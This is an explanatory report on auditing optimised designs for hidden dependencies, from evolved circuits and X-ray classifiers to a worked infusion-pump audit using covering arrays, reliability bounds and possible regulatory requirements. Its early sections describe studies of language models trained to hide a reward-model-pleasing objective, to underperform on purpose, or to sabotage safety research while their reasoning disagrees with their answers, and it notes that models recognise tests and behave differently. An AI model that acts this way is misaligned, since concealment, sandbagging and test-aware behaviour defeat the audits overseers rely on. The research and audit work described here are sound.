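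*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective that is known to exist. To plant the objective, the researchers first trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which indicates that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

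Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and its training data | 3 | 3 |
| Conversation with the model only | 1 | 0 |

The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the training data, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. An odd component could lead a team to the documents from which the model had learned about chocolate.

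One team's failure can't show that conversation alone never works. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the planted objective came from documents that described it in plain words. No sentence in the training data describes a shortcut such as relying on the sharpness of an X-ray. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a harder version, in which auditors could not reliably identify models trained to underperform on purpose.

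Thompson and Layzell had complete access to their circuit's configuration and evolutionary history but never found its timer, because neither contained it. By contrast, an auditor with access to a trained network's data and weights can examine most of the places where a dependency can be.

Access to a model's written reasoning also helps. In earlier tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI compared that reasoning with what the models told users. When Claude Mythos Preview was continuing sabotage already discussed earlier in the record, its reasoning and outward behaviour disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two older Claude models. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed most of those disagreements.

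### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting bad behaviour in older Claude models, using a test of fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test, the obvious remedy once auditors find a problem, improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The behaviour improved mostly under the conditions in which training rewarded it, as expected from the argument about selection. This is a danger for a regulator because the developer could report a real, repeatable gain on the same test that had exposed the problem.

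Other training in the same work carried over much better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the fictional test to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Thompson could guide the evolution of his circuit only through the score, while developers of language models can explain at least some of their intentions in the training material.

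### Whether evolved circuits are a fair warning

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the tone discriminator and the accidental radio to argue that even a simple search can satisfy a formal criterion in a way its user never expected or intended, and that more powerful searches call for more caution. Lehman and colleagues go further and suggest that such surprises may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems".

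On this view, the physical details are incidental. The radio, the braking program that overflowed a number and the kernel that copied the right answer from memory have nothing in common physically, but each earned a high score in a way that whoever wrote the scoring rule had not intended. The same is true of the pneumonia classifier, which was trained by gradient descent on digital hardware.

The opposing view is that the most memorable details of the story are the ones that apply least to learned software. Disconnected cells that affect the output are eerie, but a file of weights contains nothing like them. Someone who takes the story literally might test a classifier on several processors and at several temperatures but never ask which hospitals supplied the images.

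*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) raises a more general objection to the inference from "many bad solutions fit the training data" to "training will probably find a bad one". Belrose and Pope point out that, by this reasoning, neural networks should fail on almost all new data, because networks that memorise their examples vastly outnumber those that generalise. In practice, trained networks generalise well. Belrose and Pope were writing about AI systems that scheme against their developers, but the point also applies to hidden dependencies, especially for language models, whose broad training data leaves far fewer conditions constant than two tones on one bench did.

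The objection succeeds against using evolved circuits to estimate how often learned software will fail. It has less force against the narrower claim that a good score under *c*₀ is weak evidence about other conditions. The X-ray studies support that claim directly, with a change of hospital corresponding to a change of chip. Belrose and Pope's example is generalisation to new data, but that usually means new data from the same source, on which the pneumonia classifier did well.

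The circuits are the poorest guide to learned software on test recognition, because they understate the problem. Thompson's chip could not distinguish an experiment from ordinary use, so each test he ran showed how it really behaved under that condition. A learned model can recognise a test and act differently because of it. Broader training does not obviously help here, since it also teaches a model what tests look like, and the share of Anthropic's audits in which test recognition affected a model's choice has risen with its recent models.

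## What an audit for hidden dependencies could require

Unlike some language models, circuits and image classifiers can't detect an audit, so an auditor can learn a lot about them by changing their conditions and watching what happens. The procedure below, which no regulator requires in full, combines methods that exposed the problems in evolved circuits, X-ray classifiers and program code.

1. List everything that stayed constant while the optimiser chose the design.
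2. Run the unchanged design on other units and at other sites.
3. Clamp the parts that seem idle.
4. Rebuild the design from the explanation of how it works.
5. Vary the conditions together.
6. Contain the remaining risk with monitors, a fallback and operating limits.

Suppose a company evolves a circuit for an infusion pump, a machine that pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. The circuit reads a pressure sensor on the tube and must raise an alarm when something blocks the flow. The company scores every candidate on one chip in one laboratory, with the pump plugged into the mains. The winning circuit detects every blockage in these tests. However, it keeps time by a faint ripple that the mains charger leaves in the supply voltage, so it will not work on battery power, and nobody knows this.

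### Listing what stayed constant

The auditor starts with *c*₀, the conditions present during optimisation, and lists other settings to test. For the pump, the list might have twelve entries.

| Condition | Setting during evolution | Other settings to test |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 22 °C | 5 °C; 40 °C |
| Power | Mains | Full battery; low battery |
| Chip | The original | Two more of the same model |
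| Pressure sensor | The original | Two more of the same model |
| Tubing | Brand A | Brand B; brand C |
| Fluid | Salt water | Sugar solution; fat emulsion |
| Flow rate | 100 ml an hour | 1 ml; 1,000 ml |
| Height of the pump | Level with the patient | 50 cm above; 50 cm below |
| Humidity | 45% | 15%; 90% |
| Radio interference | None | A mobile phone; surgical equipment |
| Starting state | Fresh start | Restart after an alarm; restart after a power cut |
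| Equipment on the output | Laboratory recorder | Nurse-call system; nothing |

Engineers can fill in most of this list from purchase records, the scoring program and a walk around the laboratory. Logging the conditions during the search also helps, because it shows how much each one actually varied. For an image classifier, the list would include the hospitals, scanners, image formats and disease rates in the training data.

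Auditors would still have to test each entry on a list of possible dependencies, and the list would omit any that nobody thought of. But the entry for power would prompt someone to unplug the pump.

### Moving the design and finding out why it failed

Suppose nobody does unplug it, and the company lends the pump to a hospital, where it misses blockages. Sixteen conditions differ between the hospital and the laboratory, including a few that are not on the list. Engineers could recreate the hospital's conditions in the laboratory one at a time, which might take 16 tests. They could instead find the cause in four tests by recreating half of the conditions, checking whether the pump fails, and then repeating the process on whichever half must contain the cause.

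| Test | Conditions set as at the hospital | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Works | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 9 to 12 | Fails | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | Works | 11 and 12 |
| 4 | 11 (battery power) | Fails | 11 |

Ten tests would be enough for 1,000 conditions. But halving assumes that a single condition causes the failure. Suppose the pump failed only when the battery was low and the fluid was thick. If these two conditions were in different halves, which has a probability of 8 in 15, neither half would cause a failure by itself. Engineers following the procedure would see four successes and blame condition 16, whatever the real cause. A fifth test, with only condition 16 changed, would reveal the mistake. They could then keep one half of the conditions as they were at the hospital while halving the other, and then swap the two. This would find both causes in eight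 tests, including the two that show neither half causes the failure alone.

Intermittent failures can also mislead auditors. If battery power caused a failure in 80% of runs, the failure would appear in both tests 2 and 4 only 64% of the time. Running each test three times raises the chance of seeing it at least once in both tests to 98%.

A transfer test can expose a condition that nobody listed, but only if the condition differs between the two places. If a pump is always plugged in, a European company could test it at a hundred European hospitals and never notice that its timer depends on ripple from the mains. The timer would run 20% fast in the United States, where the mains alternates at 60 Hz instead of 50 Hz.

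### Clamping and rebuilding

If the pump's circuit has 60 cells, there are 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible sets of cells to clamp. Thompson's method of clamping cells one after another takes only about 60 tests. It can reveal a cell that affects the output without a wired connection, but it can't reveal a dependence on the ripple, which arrives through the power supply.

A cell that is idle at 22 °C may be essential at 5 °C. The company could deal with this by permanently fixing the idle cells, making that version the product, and running every later test on it.

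To check their understanding of a design, engineers can write down how they think it works and build a new version from that description alone. If the new version fails, the description leaves something out, as Thompson and Layzell found with the tone discriminator. A simulated version of the pump's circuit would have a perfectly smooth power supply, so it would never raise the alarm, and the engineers would know they had not found the timer.

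If a version rebuilt from the developer's explanation works, that is weaker evidence about the explanation than if it fails. A circuit rebuilt from separate components might work because it picked up the same ripple from the same charger as the original. For a classifier, a developer who says that the network looks for cloudy areas in the lungs could test this by training a new network on images cropped to the lungs. But in the pneumonia study, most regions of the X-rays were enough to identify the hospital, so a good score would not show that the explanation was right.

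### Testing combinations with covering arrays

Twelve conditions with three settings each have 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. At an hour each, testing them all would take more than 60 years. A *covering array* is a much shorter list of runs that still includes every combination of settings for any two conditions, or for any three. This one covers every pair for four of the pump's conditions:

| Run | Temperature | Power | Fluid | Flow rate (ml an hour) |
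|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 °C | Mains | Salt water | 100 |
| 2 | 5 °C | Full battery | Sugar solution | 100 |
| 3 | 40 °C | Low battery | Fat emulsion | 100 |
| 4 | 22 °C | Full battery | Fat emulsion | 1 |
| 5 | 5 °C | Low battery | Salt water | 1 |
| 6 | 40 °C | Mains | Sugar solution | 1 |
| 7 | 22 °C | Low battery | Sugar solution | 1,000 |
| 8 | 5 °C | Mains | Fat emulsion | 1,000 |
| 9 | 40 °C | Full battery | Salt water | 1,000 |

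Nine test runs can cover every pair of settings for four conditions with three settings each, while testing every combination would take 81 runs. Covering every pair takes at least nine runs, because temperature and power alone have nine combinations and each run includes only one. For the same reason, covering every triple takes at least 27. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) prints arrays that reach both minimums, but they hold only four conditions. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists the proven minimums for covering pairs with more conditions, including 11 runs for five conditions and 14 for ten.

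Fifteen runs are enough for twelve conditions. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, shows how to merge two nine-run arrays that share three runs into a 15-run array that holds up to 15 conditions. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays*, give the array sizes for triples and sets of four.

| What the runs include | Floor | Runs for twelve conditions | Time at one hour a run |
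|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 9 | 15 | 15 hours |
| Every triple | 27 | 45 | Under 2 days |
| Every set of four | 81 | 201 | 8.4 days |
| Every combination | 531,441 | 531,441 | 60.6 years |

Colbourn and colleagues reduced the best result for triples from 57 runs to 45. They needed to find only 15 of those runs. They made another 15 by replacing every first setting with the second, every second with the third and every third with the first, and the last 15 by making the same replacements in the new runs.

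An auditor does not need to know any of this mathematics, because published programs generate such lists automatically. For 13 conditions with three settings each, sixteen of these programs produce lists of 15 to 23 runs that cover every pair of settings from different conditions. Colbourn's reference tables of the smallest known arrays were discontinued in 2025, but Grömping keeps a copy and has added many of the constructions to an R statistics package.

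Testing every pair of settings is useful only if most failures need no more than two particular settings. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report in *Combinatorial Software Testing* that testing pairs would have exposed 50% to 97% of the faults in various software studies. Testing triples exposed about 90% in each of four kinds of system, and no known fault needed more than six settings. These figures come from ordinary software, so they are only a rough guide to evolved circuits. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei say in *Automated Combinatorial Test Methods* that testing pairs is not enough for mission-critical software.

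For example, the nine runs above would all pass if the alarm failed only when cold, a low battery and a fat emulsion were combined. Run 5 is the only run that combines cold with a low battery, and it uses salt water. The 15-run array can include at most 15 of the 27 combinations of any three conditions, so it misses at least 44% of them. The 45-run array would catch the alarm fault, but it misses at least 44% of the combinations of any four conditions.

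Some faults in medical devices appear only under a particular combination of four settings. Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, studied 15 years of recalls. One error appeared only when the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time had not changed and the battery was charged. Even a test array that covered every combination of four settings would miss this error unless someone had chosen 31 days as one of the settings.

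Covering arrays also ignore the order of events. IVTeam's *Smiths Medical recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 syringe pumps* quotes a 2021 FDA notice about pumps that could deliver too much or too little of a drug. The error could occur if someone interrupted an extra or initial dose, primed the pump and restarted the infusion. Running a list of events forwards and then backwards tests every pair in both orders, but any three events in only two of their six possible orders. An auditor therefore needs separate tests for the sequences that matter most.

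### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the company fixes the battery problem and the pump then passes every test. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the pump detects 30,000 blockages without a miss, its true miss rate is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000. At two minutes a trial, ten pumps could run these trials in 100 hours. A single miss would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the engineers then changed the design to fix the problem, they would have to restart the count.

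The formula also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use, and hidden dependencies undermine both assumptions. Thirty thousand trials on ten pumps are only ten trials of anything that is fixed within a pump, such as its chip. Even if all ten pumps work, the circuit could fail on up to 26% of the chips the company buys. Similarly, if every trial takes place in the same laboratory, the company has tested the circuit in only one environment.

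The most critical aircraft functions must be far more reliable than any practical test could show. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to occur with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

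They also consider faster testing, which helps if a system rarely receives an input. If it gets one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control system gets at least ten inputs a second, so faster testing doesn't help. With an evolved circuit, speeding up the test may also change a condition the design depends on, as it would have for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's (JPL's) NAND gate that worked only with fast inputs.

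The other approach is to keep fixing faults and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to 0.08% as researchers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a useful number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. A claim like the pump's 1 in 10,000 is realistic if the trials include many chips and sites. For an aircraft function whose failure could cause a crash, testing can't replace an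 analysis of the design.

### Containing what remains

Because testing leaves some risk, the company should also limit the effects of a circuit failure. It can state operating limits, such as 5 to 40 °C, and add a monitor that warns staff when the pump is outside them, though the monitor checks only the conditions that someone listed.

A fallback can also protect against unlisted dependencies. The company could add a conventional switch that raises the alarm at a fixed pressure, and let either the switch or the evolved circuit sound it. The evolved circuit might give an earlier warning, but it could never stop the switch from sounding the alarm. If a hidden dependency made the evolved circuit fail, the patient would still have the protection of an ordinary pump.

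This arrangement produces more false alarms. IVTeam's *Principles of infusion pump safety* summarises a 2025 study of a large health system that recorded 112,875 events signalling a blockage above the pump in six months, for 389,604 infusion starts. Some of its pumps were malfunctioning. If an evolved circuit added a false alarm to 1% of that many infusions, staff would have to handle about 21 more alarms a day.

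The fallback switch must also not share the circuit's weaknesses. Suppose the switch and the circuit each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the circuit's failures have a cause that also disables the switch, such as the failure of a shared pressure sensor, both fail about once in a million hours, 100 times as often. The company should therefore give the switch its own sensor and power supply.

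A second evolved circuit would be a poor fallback if the company had scored it on the same bench, because both circuits could share a hidden dependency. Even separate teams of people make overlapping mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if failures were independent.

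### Possible requirements

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants about an AI system's operating limits, data and test evidence before discussing a detailed approval route. They could also ask what stayed the same while the optimiser chose the design. The table lists that question and the other steps as possible requirements.

| Possible requirement | Aircraft | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
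| List everything held constant during optimisation | New for chips; extends the operational design domain (ODD) for neural networks | Extends the list of hazards under ISO 14971 |
| Test unchanged copies on several units and at separate sites | Extends environmental tests, which often use one unit | Separate sites exist as a draft FDA recommendation for AI; extends production-unit tests for hardware |
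| Clamp or remove parts that no requirement explains, then test that version | Extends the tracing of a design to its requirements | New |
| Rebuild the design from its explanation and report any failure | New | New |
| Cover every pair of listed conditions, and every triple for critical functions | Pairs exist in EASA's guidance for neural networks; triples are new | Extends the breakdown of results by site and equipment |
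| Add a monitor and a separate fallback | Monitoring exists in EASA's guidance; extends existing use of redundant computers | Extends risk control under ISO 14971 |
| Repeat the relevant tests when a listed constant changes | Extends EASA's reassessment for new operating conditions | Extends change control to changes by suppliers |

Regulators could start by requiring the list of constants for every optimised part. The list takes little effort to produce, it gives reviewers something specific to challenge, and most of the later tests depend on it. The other requirements could vary with the potential harm. For an aircraft function at level D, where a failure would have minor consequences, a transfer test might be enough. For levels A and B, or medical software that could kill someone, the company would complete every step and cover triples.

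A failed rebuild should be a warning, not grounds for automatic rejection, because few companies could rebuild an image classifier from a written explanation. The company could then either find the missing mechanism or provide more transfer tests and a stronger fallback.

The last requirement in the table covers changes after approval. If the pump's maker bought a different charger, the requirement would call for new tests even though the evolved circuit had not changed. For a diagnostic classifier, the requirement would also depend on the scanner company or the hospital telling the manufacturer about an image-processing update, which no current rule guarantees.

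### Cost and unlisted conditions

The test runs for a small circuit are quick, which could help answer manufacturers who might object to the cost. Forty-five one-hour runs take less than two days, while the search that produced the tone discriminator took two to three weeks. In ten commercial software projects that Kuhn and colleagues describe, testers who covered every pair found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as testers who chose cases by hand, and 13% more in total. Justin Hunter, who ran that study, heads a company that sells tools for this kind of testing, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence.

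Someone also has to know the right answer for every run. That is easy for the pump, because the tester blocks the tube. Testing a classifier requires patients with a confirmed diagnosis from each combination of scanner, hospital and disease stage, and some combinations may be too rare to test. The cost of an audit will therefore vary between types of product much more than one would expect from the number of runs alone.

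The more fundamental objection is that people can't list conditions they haven't thought of, but companies can estimate how many they have missed. Suppose two teams work separately. The first lists 20 conditions, the second lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the conditions, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. The two lists contain 23 different conditions, so about two are missing. Engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is probably higher.

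Testing at randomly chosen sites doesn't require a list of conditions to test. If the pump works at 20 randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of hospitals where it fails is 14%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 hospitals with no failures. These tests can detect dependencies on unlisted conditions that vary between hospitals, but not on a condition that is the same everywhere today and changes next year.

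### Restricting the optimiser instead

Some engineers would rather avoid the problem by restricting optimisers to designs that people can analyse. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argues similarly about software that must meet deadlines. He doubts that statistics are the right answer when nobody can guarantee how long a program will take on a particular processor. He would choose a predictable processor and prove a limit on the program's running time.

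For the most critical functions, the 3/*n* bound is a strong argument for this view. Three billion hours of testing are impossible, but static timing analysis and equivalence checking can cover conditions and inputs that nobody tests. Restrictions can also make the search easier, as they did when JPL limited where a gate's inputs could connect. However, a restricted search can no longer find designs that use physics in unfamiliar ways, which was the attraction of unconstrained evolution.

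The pump's makers would struggle to justify letting the search go beyond clocked logic, because a conventional circuit can detect the rise in pressure when a tube is blocked. If an evolved circuit gave a much earlier warning at low flow rates, patients might benefit, but the company should first check whether a search restricted to clocked logic could do as well. Regulators could require that comparison whenever a company proposes a design that standard methods can't analyse.

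Restricting the circuit doesn't restrict what a program learns from its data, as the pneumonia classifier showed. Developers can sometimes replace such a model with a short, readable formula, like the one for detecting dyskinesia, but nobody knows how to write such a formula for every diagnosis from an image. When no analysable version performs well enough, developers can either audit and contain the model or not use it.
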